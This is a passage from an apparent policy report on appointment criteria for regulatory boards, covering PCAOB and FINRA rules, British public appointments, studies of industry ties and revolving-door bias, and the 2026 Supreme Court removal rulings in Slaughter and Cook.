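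The SEC has other ways to change the board. Eight days before the appointments, the SEC (2026) approved a budget that cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%. These cuts may change who is willing to serve. The board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026) in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

In an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a former board member argues that the limit of two accountants on the board helps to create a "critical knowledge gap", above all about technology. Auditors now use machine learning to search millions of transactions for signs of fraud, but the former member says the board has given them no substantive guidance. The former member would prefer Congress to move the board's work into the SEC. If that doesn't happen, the former member suggests that a group of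 accountants with recent experience and no conflicts of interest should draft standards for the board to consider.

The complaint is only partly about the membership rule. The article also says that most of the staff who write the standards lack recent audit experience, and the board could hire auditors without a change in the law. Also, a third accountant might not know much about machine learning. A drafting group still has merit because it would bring current knowledge into the work without giving practitioners more votes.

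### FINRA's public majority

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American brokers under the SEC's supervision, and some proposals for overseeing AI developers use it as a model. Its board has seats for the brokerage industry, but FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public governors to outnumber industry governors.

FINRA's by-laws give three industry seats to small firms, three to large firms, one to medium-sized firms and three to particular lines of business, such as investment companies. In January 2026 FINRA counted 12 public seats, ten industry seats and one for its chief executive. If all 23 governors vote, the industry governors can win with the support of the chief executive and one public governor.

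Much therefore depends on who counts as public. FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation* classify people as industry governors if they have been an officer, employee or controlling owner of a broker within the past year. Someone who left a brokerage 13 months ago can take a public seat if they have no other material business relationship with the industry. By comparison, the gap is five years for an accountant who chairs the PCAOB.

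FINRA's board chooses its own public governors from names put forward by a nominating committee. At least half of the governors on that committee must be public governors. The *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in claims against brokers, warns that public governors who share the industry's outlook offer only "a veneer of investor protection". On an evenly divided committee, one such governor could give the industry's side a majority. PIABA's members have a stake in the matter, but the weakness they describe follows from the by-laws.

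Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James, currently chairs FINRA's board. Randall (2026), in *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*, reported his re-election in July. The by-law gives the chair little power beyond running meetings.

FINRA's public majority may not last. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), from the minor outlet Bureaucracy Times, reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to approve a change that would let industry representatives hold a majority. It says the public majority dates from reforms that followed SEC enforcement action in 1996 against FINRA's predecessor.

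### The British route

British ministers appoint the chairs and outside board members of many regulators through a common procedure, set out in the government's Governance Code on Public Appointments. Officials write a new job advertisement for each vacancy, and it contains much of the detail about who is qualified. American statutes set a few standing criteria and leave the search to the White House.

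The minister first agrees the job description, the pay and the membership of an assessment panel. The department then advertises the post. The panel, which includes an official and an independent member, sifts the applications, interviews a shortlist and tells the minister which candidates are "appointable". The minister chooses one of them or rejects them all and starts again. For some posts, a parliamentary committee questions the minister's choice in public but cannot veto it.

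The code does not limit how many members can come from one party. Candidates declare recent political activity, and the government publishes the successful candidate's declaration, but the activity does not disqualify them. A minister can appoint someone the panel found unappointable, but must first consult the Commissioner for Public Appointments, who regulates the process, and then justify the decision publicly.

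The Institute for Government, a London think tank, argued in *Reforming public appointments* (2022) that appointment competitions took too long and that ministers had too much scope to influence them. It wanted ministers to lose the power to appoint people a panel had rejected.

The search for a chair of Ofcom, the communications regulator, shows how a minister can press for a candidate without using that power. In 2021 a panel found Paul Dacre, a former editor of the *Daily Mail*, unappointable. The government, which had been widely reported to favour him, reopened the competition with a revised job description. Dacre was free to apply again but withdrew that November, and the post went to Michael Grade, a Conservative peer who had run several broadcasters.

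The panel did make it politically damaging for ministers to get their way, since the newspapers followed the affair for months. But criteria are weak protection if a minister can rewrite them after losing. The Indian government got round its selection committees in a similar way, by asking for two names instead of one. Ministers' accountability for the people they appoint is a good reason to let them choose from the panel's list, but not to let them change the criteria halfway through.

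### Should the law require industry experts?

Warrick Smith (1997), in *Utility Regulators*, argued that the law usually should not require some or all members to have technical expertise in the regulated industry or long experience of working in it. He accepted that it might ask for significant experience or training in a broad field such as economics, law or finance. He was writing for the World Bank, mainly about developing countries that were selling their electricity, water and telephone companies and needed new regulators.

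Smith thought such a requirement was unnecessary because staff and consultants could supply the technical knowledge. He also thought it could do harm by shrinking the pool of candidates and excluding people with a broader view.

Smith's most interesting objection concerns regulators that cover several industries. Suppose a three-member commission regulates electricity, water and telephones, with one expert in each. In an electricity case, the other two members know less than their colleague and have little reason to challenge her. They may also expect the same deference when their own industries come up. The electricity expert becomes what Smith calls the "de facto regulator" for her industry. The commission then loses the advantages that lead governments to choose a group over a single regulator, which Smith says include more points of view and better resistance to improper influence, because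 an electricity company needs to win over only one person.

Smith was equally doubtful about giving seats to representatives of firms and consumers. He predicted that the board would grow because neither group has a single interest, so each would demand several seats. FINRA's 23-seat board, which has separate places for small, medium-sized and large firms, fits this prediction well. He added that the voting rules on such a board largely determine whose interests prevail. If firms and consumers have equal numbers of seats and a government representative has the casting vote, short-term politics will tend to determine the board's decisions.

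Much of this holds up, but the claim about staff and consultants is weaker where experts are few. Consultants come from the same small pool as board members and may have the same clients. Smith himself warned that a regulator must make sure its contractors are free of improper influence from the firms. The OECD found that some regulators already struggle to hire IT and data specialists. If a board has no technical members and only two good engineers on its staff, those engineers may become the de facto regulators, even though no minister or senate has examined them.

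Reserved technical seats give the board someone who can recognize weak staff advice or a firm's implausible explanation. They also limit whom a president can appoint. The law lets a president appoint a loyal friend with no relevant knowledge to the FTC, but to give that friend a technical seat on the NTSB, the president would have to describe them as a transport expert. A determined president might do so anyway, especially since the NTSB's categories are broad. Kelliher expects loyalty to become the main qualification at American commissions now that presidents can dismiss more of their members at will. If he is right, written requirements will matter more than they did when custom was strong, although he also expects legal challenges to them.

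Reserving more than one seat for experts whose knowledge overlaps would answer Smith's point about deference. Two members who both understand electricity can disagree in front of their colleagues, who then have to think about the question themselves. The PCAOB's two accountants can do this, at least in principle. The NTSB's law allows such overlap because it doesn't assign one seat to each field. Smith had in mind a rule of one expert per industry, which is the version most likely to go wrong.

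If the law reserves only a minority of seats for specialists, the commission needs fewer people from a small pool. The law should not describe the required expertise too precisely, because a field can change faster than a statute. An auditor who retired before auditors began using machine learning still satisfies the PCAOB's rule.

### Tribunals and commissions compared

Commissions can also bring in experts case by case, much as tribunals do. The NRC has no expertise rule for its own members, but the U.S. Code lets it set up three-member licensing boards to hold hearings and decide whether to grant, suspend or revoke a licence. One member must know how to run a hearing. The other two, who can be engineers, must have technical or other qualifications that suit the issues. The NRC may keep a panel of qualified people to choose from. Board members can come from its own staff or from private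 life, and the U.S. Code provides for daily pay for the outsiders.

The table compares the usual forms of the two institutions, with examples where practice varies.

| | Specialist tribunals | Multi-member commissions |
|---|---|---|
| **Selector** | Judges or practitioners often draw up the shortlist, though a minister chooses the Competition Appeal Tribunal's experts | A president or minister usually chooses. The US Senate confirms most commissioners, while a British panel decides who is appointable |
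| **Expertise rule** | Strict for legal members. For experts it ranges from proven technical knowledge at the Unified Patent Court to no statutory rule at the Competition Appeal Tribunal | None at the FTC, SEC or NRC. The NTSB reserves at least three of five seats and the PCAOB exactly two |
| **Treatment of ties** | Part-time members may often keep outside work, but disclose ties and withdraw from affected cases | US commissioners give up other jobs. Rules on past employment are short or absent, and many boards limit members from one party |
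| **Tenure** | Fixed terms, often part-time, such as a maximum of eight years at the Competition Appeal Tribunal | Usually full-time in the US, with staggered terms of five to seven years. The President can now dismiss FTC members at will |
| **Powers** | Decide individual disputes, usually subject to appeal | Often make rules, inspect or investigate firms, and bring or decide cases. The NTSB investigates and recommends |
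| **Typical failure** | A part-time expert rules on a point that matters to clients or colleagues | Seats go to loyalists or stay empty, or the board defers to one expert |

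## Do experts with ties to an industry decide differently, and is their knowledge worth the bias?

American law gives accountants exactly two of the five seats on the auditors' regulator. That rule makes sense if accountants know things the other members don't and would favour their own profession if they had a majority. Researchers have tested both ideas, though mostly on grant reviewers, drug advisers and agency staff, who make thousands of recorded decisions. They found that ties affect some decisions, but the effect depends heavily on the kind of tie.

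### Grant reviewers who know the applicant's field

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has committees of working scientists score applications and funds them almost strictly in order of score until the money runs out. A scientist can best judge the proposals closest to her own research, but she may also want more money to go to that kind of research. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, measured the effects of this expertise and this bias separately.

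It isn't enough to count how often reviewers back applicants from their own area, because those applicants may simply be better. An earlier draft, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, describes how she got round this with records of almost 100,000 applications:

1. Li counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the five years before the meeting.
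2. She compared applicants at the same meeting whom the same total number of reviewers had cited. They differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent members, who serve for four years and have more influence than temporary members with similar scientific records.
3. She estimated the quality of rejected applications as well as funded ones. Applicants for these large grants have often almost finished the research they propose, so they commonly publish it even if they get no money. Li matched the title of each application to papers that the applicant published soon after the meeting, and counted the citations to those papers.
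4. She then checked how the effect of related reviewers varied with quality. Bias should help related applicants whether their work is good or bad. Better information should help the strong ones and hurt the weak ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee with no related members funds 10% of weak applications and 30% of strong ones. A related member who was biased but no better informed might raise those rates to 15% and 35%. One who was better informed but unbiased might change them to 5% and 35%. One who was both biased and better informed would leave the rate for weak applications at 10% and raise the rate for strong ones to 40%. A general rise in funding therefore suggests bias, and a wider gap between the rates for strong and weak applications suggests expertise.

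Li's draft also has a formal model of when a committee should listen to a biased expert. The committee gains Q\*, the proposal's true quality, if it funds the proposal, and U if it spends the money elsewhere. The reviewer sees an imperfect signal of quality, which is more precise for a related proposal (Q₁) than for an unrelated one (Q₀). He recommends an unrelated proposal when the quality he expects, given the signal, exceeds the value of the alternative, or E(Q\*|Q₀) > U. A related proposal also brings him a personal benefit B, so he recommends it when E(Q\*|Q₁) > U − B. The committee can still gain by following his advice if B is at or below a threshold, B\*. Above that threshold, his recommendation is not informative enough, so the committee ignores him and never funds the proposal.

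In the draft, Li estimated that committees favoured related applicants but were also better at picking out strong work among them. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an improvement in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation. Treating these applicants as unrelated would remove both the favouritism and the insight, and Li estimated that the quality of funded research, measured by later publications and citations, would fall by 2% to 3%. In the published article, Li concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

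Citations are an imperfect measure of quality here because they reflect what scientists in the field find interesting. The reviewers belong to that field, so some of their apparent insight may be a taste they share with colleagues. The estimate also leaves out harms that take longer to appear. Li told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect reviewers to be biased against them may put less effort into their research and applications. According to a summary of the article by the American Economic Association, a "clubby" field may also put off students from minorities or rural institutions altogether.

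### Drug advisers with money at stake

Li studied reviewers who shared a research interest with applicants. Financial ties may affect decisions differently, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long records of them. The agency asks committees of outside experts, many of them academics, to vote on questions about a drug, such as whether the evidence supports approval. The votes are advisory, and the agency makes the decision.

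Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of the drug committees between 1997 and 2011. She compared members with no financial ties to any affected company to those tied only to the drug's sponsor (the company seeking approval) and those tied to both the sponsor and its competitors.

Members tied only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it compared with members who had no ties. If untied members split evenly, that means about a 60% chance of a favourable vote instead of 50%. Members tied to competitors as well had 1.16 times the odds of untied members, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds, or about an 83% chance on the same assumption.

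The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), which summarises the study, reports the same pattern for other kinds of tie. Members who owned part of the sponsor, or gave paid talks for it but not for its competitors, were more likely to support it. Members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support it than members with no ties.

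A regulator that simply counted ties would have treated the members with several companies as the most compromised. There are a few plausible reasons why they voted much like members with no ties:

- Their interests may offset each other, because approval of one company's drug can take sales from another's.
- Someone with several paying companies doesn't depend on any one of them.
- Companies may compete for the experts with the best reputations, who have the most to lose by appearing biased.

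The voting records alone can't show which of these explanations is right. Pham-Kanter warned in an interview with Relias Media that a simple tally of ties would remove "some good along with the bad".

The votes don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, either. A doctor may have joined a drugmaker's advisory board because they already believed in its drug, and in that case banning the payment wouldn't change the belief. The votes also don't show who was right. The conference paper *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) points out that ties to industry may go with expertise, so the members with ties could in principle have been the better judges. The result for spread ties is not statistically significant, but it doesn't rule out a small bias.

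### Why a biased vote may not change the result

Other studies have found weaker evidence that ties affect votes. Two before Pham-Kanter's, one commissioned by the FDA, found no statistically significant link between members' ties and their votes. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported research that found little practical effect on vote outcomes. A later systematic review by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, covered 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022 and called the evidence on members' votes mixed.

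Much of this disagreement could arise because a biased member rarely decides the result on a large committee. At the median meeting in Pham-Kanter's data, about 13% of the participants had a reported conflict. Suppose 15 people vote and two of them have ties only to the sponsor. If each is ten percentage points more likely to support the drug, the sponsor gains an average of 0.2 votes, which would change the result only when the committee was almost evenly divided. On a regulator's board of five, one biased member has a fifth of the votes and would change the result more often.

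Many of the recorded conflicts would not have favoured the sponsor. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest*, a study of the FDA's committee for gastrointestinal drugs, found that members with conflicts cast 74 of 476 votes, and in 41 of those the tie was to a competitor. If researchers or regulators group ties to sponsors with ties to competitors, opposite effects can cancel out and the combined category will appear harmless.

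Bias appears stronger among the people who speak at the public part of these meetings than among members. Gentilini and her co-authors found that speakers with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to testify in a drug's favour, with odds 3.0 to 6.1 times as high. The Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) describes a newer study of 1,481 testimonies, in which 43% of speakers disclosed some kind of conflict. The FDA chooses members for their expertise and checks their disclosure statements for disqualifying conflicts, as Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues (2017) explain in *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior*. This may explain why members' bias is milder. The studies of members therefore measure the bias left after some screening, and they can't show how members would vote if the FDA accepted everyone.

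### Two accounts of the revolving door

A drug adviser's ties are usually to companies that already pay her. A firm that could hire an official later may also influence her, and economists disagree about whether that prospect makes her more lenient or stricter.

Under the capture account, officials go easy on firms that might employ them, while under the skill-signalling account, officials who want a private-sector job work harder and enforce the rules more strictly to show employers their expertise. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) argues that officials' incentives depend on why firms hire former officials. Officials have a reason to acquire technical knowledge if firms hire for it, but to make friends and avoid enemies if firms hire for influence over old colleagues.

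### Patent examiners

The best evidence for the capture account comes from the US patent office, whose examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents. After a few years, many leave for law firms that file patent applications. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a lawyer can start at a firm on up to $160,000. In the working paper *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018, revised 2024), Tabakovic and Wollmann linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

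They wrote the decision as y = θx + η + ε, where y is the protection an examiner gives a firm's applications, x is how much the examiner wants to work for the firm, and η and ε together are the protection the examiner believes the firm should receive. Capture means that θ is greater than zero. This is hard to test because η may be correlated with x. An examiner who admires a firm's work may both approve its applications and want to join it.

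This problem is smaller because the office assigns applications more or less at random within each narrow technical group, so examiners can't pick easy cases from a favourite firm. The data also make it possible to adjust for examiners who were generally generous and firms that generally filed good applications. Even after these adjustments, examiners granted 12.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, an increase of about 8.5 percentage points on an average grant rate of 63%.

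The leniency also extended to firms that might have hired the examiner but didn't. Examiners' grant rates were about five percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. They also favoured firms near the university where they had studied, which is where they tended to look for work. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such preference. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners. The hope of a job explains these patterns much better than admiration for one firm does.

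These grants also appear to have protected weaker inventions. When an examiner granted a patent to a future employer, later patents cited it 21% to 27% less often than they cited comparable patents. Patents granted to future employers also gave broader protection.

Tabakovic and Wollmann think that tacit understandings or social norms could have produced their results, and do not claim that examiners made explicit deals. They also warn that their findings alone don't justify limits on where examiners may work next. Such limits could deter talented people from joining, and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder even as it biases them.

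### Enforcement lawyers and bank supervisors

Studies of financial regulators give more support to the skill-signalling account. DeHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil SEC cases over false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms. Because 93% of the cases settled, the researchers judged a lawyer's toughness by the damages, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally, rather than by the share of cases won.

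SEC lawyers who later joined law firms obtained higher damages than their colleagues in the cases that included damages. Their cases were about as likely as their colleagues' to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The toughest lawyers were those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. When the future employer was at the 75th percentile for such work rather than the median, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely.

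However, by some measures, enforcement was weaker among lawyers who were based in Washington and later joined specialist firms, and among those who went to firms with many former SEC staff. Both groups had better access than most to influential people at the SEC, so these results fit the capture account. In the published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) still judge that the evidence as a whole favours the skill-signalling account.

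DeHaan and his co-authors also looked at lawyers who had joined the SEC from private law firms, which bears most directly on appointment criteria. They found no systematic difference between these lawyers' results and those of their colleagues. That is mildly reassuring about past private-sector employment, but this part of the data covers only 195 lawyer-case pairings. Someone who had spent ten years at a company under investigation, rather than at a law firm, might also behave differently.

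A more serious limitation is that the study could cover only cases the SEC had already brought. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could help it more by never opening a case. As an indirect test, the study looked at cases that had drawn heavy media attention, which the SEC could hardly have dropped, and found no sign that lawyers were more lenient in them. That helps a little, but the SEC doesn't publish the names of people it investigated and did not charge.

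Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tracked how many people moved between American bank supervision and the private sector, and compared the numbers with enforcement in different states. Liberty Street Economics (2015), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains that if banks reward leniency with jobs, fewer supervisors should leave for banks when enforcement is strict. Lucca and his co-authors found that more people left at those times, although even more joined.

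They favour "regulatory schooling", a version of the skill-signalling account in which supervisors gain knowledge at work that banks will pay for. Strict enforcement makes that knowledge more valuable. But a bank under heavy scrutiny may want both knowledge and friends inside the regulator. State-level figures are also too broad to determine whether a particular supervisor was lenient with a particular bank.

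*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* found that firms that hire former officials were more likely to have a chief risk officer and a risk committee on the board, which suggests that they often wanted help in managing risk. It found little sign of lower fines or less enforcement in the two years before and after the hire. It concludes only that any exchange of favours "is not flagrant", because its data covered only enforcement that regulators had made public.

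### Why the results differ

Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how an examiner treated the firm that later hired him, while deHaan and his co-authors measured how tough a lawyer was in general. Both findings can be true, because an official could build a reputation for toughness and still go easy on one firm. Studies of averages, like those of SEC lawyers and bank supervisors, could easily miss this kind of favouritism.

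Studies of private credit-rating analysts suggest that skilled analysts can still favour future employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe two studies in which analysts gave modestly higher ratings to companies they later joined. In one of them, the analysts who moved were also more accurate overall, apparently because employers were hiring the better analysts.

The number of possible employers probably matters too. An SEC lawyer can annoy one law firm and still find work at dozens of others that admire her record. In an industry with four firms, every case involves a possible employer, and an official may be unwilling to antagonise a quarter of the market. The leniency that examiners showed towards firms in one postal district could then extend to the whole industry. But firms in a small industry may hire a tough official anyway because experts are scarce. None of these studies covers a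 market that small, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

### How far this evidence applies to a regulator's board

An NIH committee differs from a regulator in its size and in whom its mistakes harm. It typically has 15 to 30 permanent members and 10 to 20 temporary ones, so one person's bias has little weight. It divides a fixed budget among competing scientists, so an undeserved grant mainly hurts another applicant, whereas a regulator that is too lenient can harm people who have never heard of the case. Li's finding that expertise is worth its bias therefore applies most directly to intellectual closeness, such as having worked on the same problem or published with someone in the industry, and gives little reason to put a firm's shareholder on a board.

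A drug committee is closer to a regulator, because it judges a company's product and a mistake can harm patients. But it only advises, and it considers one company's drug at a time. It doesn't choose whom to investigate, inspect premises or impose fines. Patent examiners and SEC lawyers have legal powers, but they are staff. Examiners often join straight from university and leave within a few years, whereas a commissioner may be 60 and have a pension.

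The studies provide very little evidence about the senior people to whom appointment criteria apply. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, considered the research on SEC staff inconclusive and treated the movement of elites as a separate risk of capture. A commissioner can shape a rule that affects every firm in the industry, so her favour is far more valuable than a junior lawyer's. But reporters and legislators watch her more closely, so an obvious favour would be riskier.

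### Which ties to bar

The evidence favours strict rules on some ties over a ban on all of them. It is clearest for current financial ties to a single firm. On the drug committees, members who held shares only in the sponsor tended to vote in its favour, and members who sat on its advisory board showed a much stronger tendency to do so. A legislature can require new members to sell their shares and resign from advisory boards, which is a burden but keeps them eligible. Most of the commissions and supervisors in the previous sections already face such rules.

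The evidence also justifies concern about future employment, but not an automatic ban. Most exclusion rules cover what candidates did before appointment, while the clearest evidence of favouritism concerns the jobs officials took afterwards. A cooling-off period after members leave would reduce the temptation to please a firm, but it would also weaken any incentive to impress employers through good work. The OECD found that such periods can leave boards with retired people and civil servants. A legislature could limit these drawbacks by barring members only from firms whose cases they had recently decided, and by paying them while the bar lasted. In an industry of four firms, though, even this narrower bar might cover most of the jobs that suit a specialist.

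Excluding people because they once worked in the industry has much less support. The one direct comparison, a small study of SEC lawyers, found no difference. None of these studies measures how quickly loyalty to a former employer fades, so they don't show whether a legislature should copy the PCAOB's five-year gap for an accountant serving as chair or FINRA's one-year gap for public seats. A short gap is a reasonable precaution, particularly if the candidate might return to the same employer, but a long one would exclude many experts for an uncertain benefit.

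Ties to several firms are a greater concern for a commissioner who writes general rules on a regulator's board than for someone who decides individual cases, such as a tribunal member or a member of a drug committee. A drug committee member with ties to a company's competitors has reasons to vote either way on that company's drug. But when a commission decides whether every firm must pay for outside safety inspections, all the firms have the same interest. A consultant who works for four competitors might be fairly neutral in a dispute between two of them and still be a poor judge of a rule that imposes costs on all four.

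These distinctions matter most when qualified people are scarce. In the invented example from the first section, a ban on all ties cut the pool from 200 experts to 20. Suppose 60 of the 180 with ties refuse to give up a financial stake in a single firm, and the legislature bars only those 60, leaving a pool of 140. The gain would be smaller in a field where most specialists hold large stakes in their employers and can't sell them easily.

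Appointing people from outside the profession doesn't avoid the problem. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, some of whom have links to organisations that drug companies help to fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, observe that the agency has paid less attention to these members' possible conflicts than to the scientists'. A board that replaced its experts with such people would lose technical knowledge and might keep much of the industry's influence. The rules on current financial ties should therefore apply to every member, including those appointed to speak for the public.

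## Do the criteria restrain the governments that appoint?

A board member may owe something to the politicians who chose her as well as to the firms she regulates. Appointment criteria should limit whom a government can choose, but a government can usually find party loyalists who meet every written requirement, or leave seats empty. Since June 2026, an American president has been able to dismiss most commissioners at will. European Union law protects members of some regulators from dismissal, which makes the original choice matter more.

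### Stronger independence, more party appointees

In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2015), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined about 700 people whom governments in 16 West European countries appointed to top posts at 100 regulators between 1996 and 2013. The more formal independence a regulator had, the more likely its new leaders were to have ties to a party in government.

Governments have more reason to appoint a loyalist when the law makes an agency more independent. A minister who can give an agency orders, overturn its decisions and sack its head can leave a neutral expert in charge, because she can correct any decision she dislikes. If a new law takes those powers away, her only real chance to influence the agency comes when she fills the top post. A loyal appointee will often do what she would have ordered. He will also stay in office if her party loses the next election,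 so the party keeps some influence in opposition.

Other explanations could account for part of the result. Governments may give the most independence to regulators of politically important industries, and would care who ran those regulators however independent they were. Secure posts also make good rewards for party service. Party ties are also an imperfect measure of loyalty, because appointees who have them may not be obedient, and some loyal appointees have never held a party post that a researcher could find.

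Still, the finding changes how to read Hanretty and Koop's evidence that the heads of formally independent agencies tend to survive a change of government. Some who stay on, though independent of the current ministers, may be loyal to the previous government that appointed them and share its politics.

### Do party limits bring in real opponents?

Sceptics long doubted that American party limits achieved much, because a president could fill the remaining seats with members of the opposing party who agreed with him.

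Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel tested that suspicion in *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018). They gathered data on 578 appointees to 23 agencies over six presidencies and used campaign donations to estimate each person's political views. They found that in recent decades, appointees from the other party have been real ideological opponents of those from the president's party.

They attribute this largely to American parties sorting themselves by ideology. In the early 1980s, a Republican president could choose among many conservative Democrats. Such candidates became scarce as conservatives left the Democratic Party and liberals left the Republican Party. The party limits therefore became more effective, although Congress had barely changed their wording.

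Donations show where someone stands between left and right, but not how they vote on a merger or a safety rule. Two opponents on a board of five can't outvote the majority, but they can publish dissents and tell Congress what the majority would prefer to keep quiet. The finding also depends on someone filling the opposition's seats.

### The empty opposition seats

After President Trump returned to office in 2025, he stopped filling the seats that party-balance rules bar his own party from holding. Piper counts 33 full-time boards and commissions, 23 of which have some kind of party-balance rule, in *Dismantling Independence*, a report for the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works to improve the federal government. Nine of the 23 had no Democratic members at the time of the count, a few months before the Supreme Court ruled on dismissals.

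Trump fired or tried to fire 16 Democrats on 11 of these boards. Over the same period, the Senate confirmed 12 new Republicans and no Democrats. Earlier presidents of both parties had generally kept members of the other party on the boards. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law, and through 2020 the Senate confirmed about 90% of its members in bipartisan pairs.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which orders recalls of dangerous toys and appliances, should have five members but has shrunk to one. Trump removed its three Democrats in May 2025, and one of the two remaining Republicans then resigned, leaving the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, with the commission's full authority. According to Piper, the commission has since issued safety standards and changed its cost-benefit method in a way that lowers the value it puts on children's lives.

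None of this breaks the party limit, because one Republican is within the maximum of three. The removals did break the dismissal law then in force, which the Supreme Court later rejected.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case in which the Court upheld this protection for FTC commissioners.

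On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her by six votes to three. The majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) starts from the clause of the Constitution that vests "the executive Power" in a president. The argument runs in four steps:

1. One person holds all of the executive power.
2. Officials who use that power do so on the president's behalf.
3. The president can answer to voters for their decisions only if he can dismiss them.
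4. Congress therefore can't restrict his power to do so.

The Supreme Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that treated the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, and so outside the president's control. Chief Justice Roberts answered that an agency uses executive power when it enforces an act of Congress against private parties.

He identified three powers that put the FTC clearly in that category: it makes rules with the force of law, it investigates businesses and enforces its rules through its own hearings, and it sues in federal court for the remedies it chooses. Joseph Kelliher, the former energy regulator, concludes in the Yale Journal on Regulation that members of any commission with even one of these powers now presumably serve at will. Congress would face the same limit if it gave such powers to a new commission for AI developers.

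The justices disagreed most sharply about how the threat of dismissal affects a regulator. The majority argued that it connects officials to the voters through the president, and that agencies insulated from the president often become more subservient to Congress. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, repeated the 1935 Court's view that an official cannot be relied on to resist the will of someone who can dismiss her at pleasure. She argued that Congress protected commissioners because it wanted some decisions to depend on expertise and judgment.

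Justice Gorsuch joined the majority and also recounted the appointment of William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 case. Humphrey joined the FTC in 1925 after losing a race for the Senate. His main qualification seems to have been loyalty to the Republican Party, though his close connections with lumber companies in the Northwest, whose industry the FTC had recently investigated, may also have helped. The commissioner at the centre of the leading case on independence therefore had ties to both a party and an industry, and the FTC's statute, which required no expertise, did not prevent his appointment.

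### The Federal Reserve and other open questions

On the same day, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, which sets American interest rates. Trump had tried to dismiss her over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Federal Reserve Act gives board members 14-year terms and lets a president remove them only "for cause". The Court upheld this protection by five votes to four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

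The majority relied on history. It thought that the Federal Reserve continued the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in the decades after independence and which managed the currency without full presidential control. It also held that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, perhaps only in writing. She could stay in office while she fought the case. The Court did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would justify her removal.

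Justice Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook* and wrote that the two decisions were in serious tension. The exception will help few other regulators, because hardly any can point to a similar body from the founding period, and a regulator for a new technology can't.

*Slaughter* left three other groups of officials in doubt:

- The majority did not decide whether Congress can protect judges of specialist courts within the government, such as the Tax Court.
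- It suggested that bodies with only investigative and informative powers might fall outside the rule.
- It said nothing definite about "inferior officers", who work under a more senior appointee. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that the reasoning might reach them, and perhaps ordinary civil servants too.

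Lower courts have begun to fill these gaps. On 31 October 2026 Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed a suit by Alvin Brown, whom Trump had removed from the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents. The fullest account, *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026), is from RedState, a partisan conservative outlet, but *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal* (Hoff, 2026) confirms the outcome. Friedrich accepted that Trump had violated the statute but held that the Constitution overrode it. She classed both the board's accident investigations and its power to issue binding regulations as executive functions. The NTSB mainly investigates and recommends, so if higher courts agree with her, the exception for investigative bodies will be very narrow.

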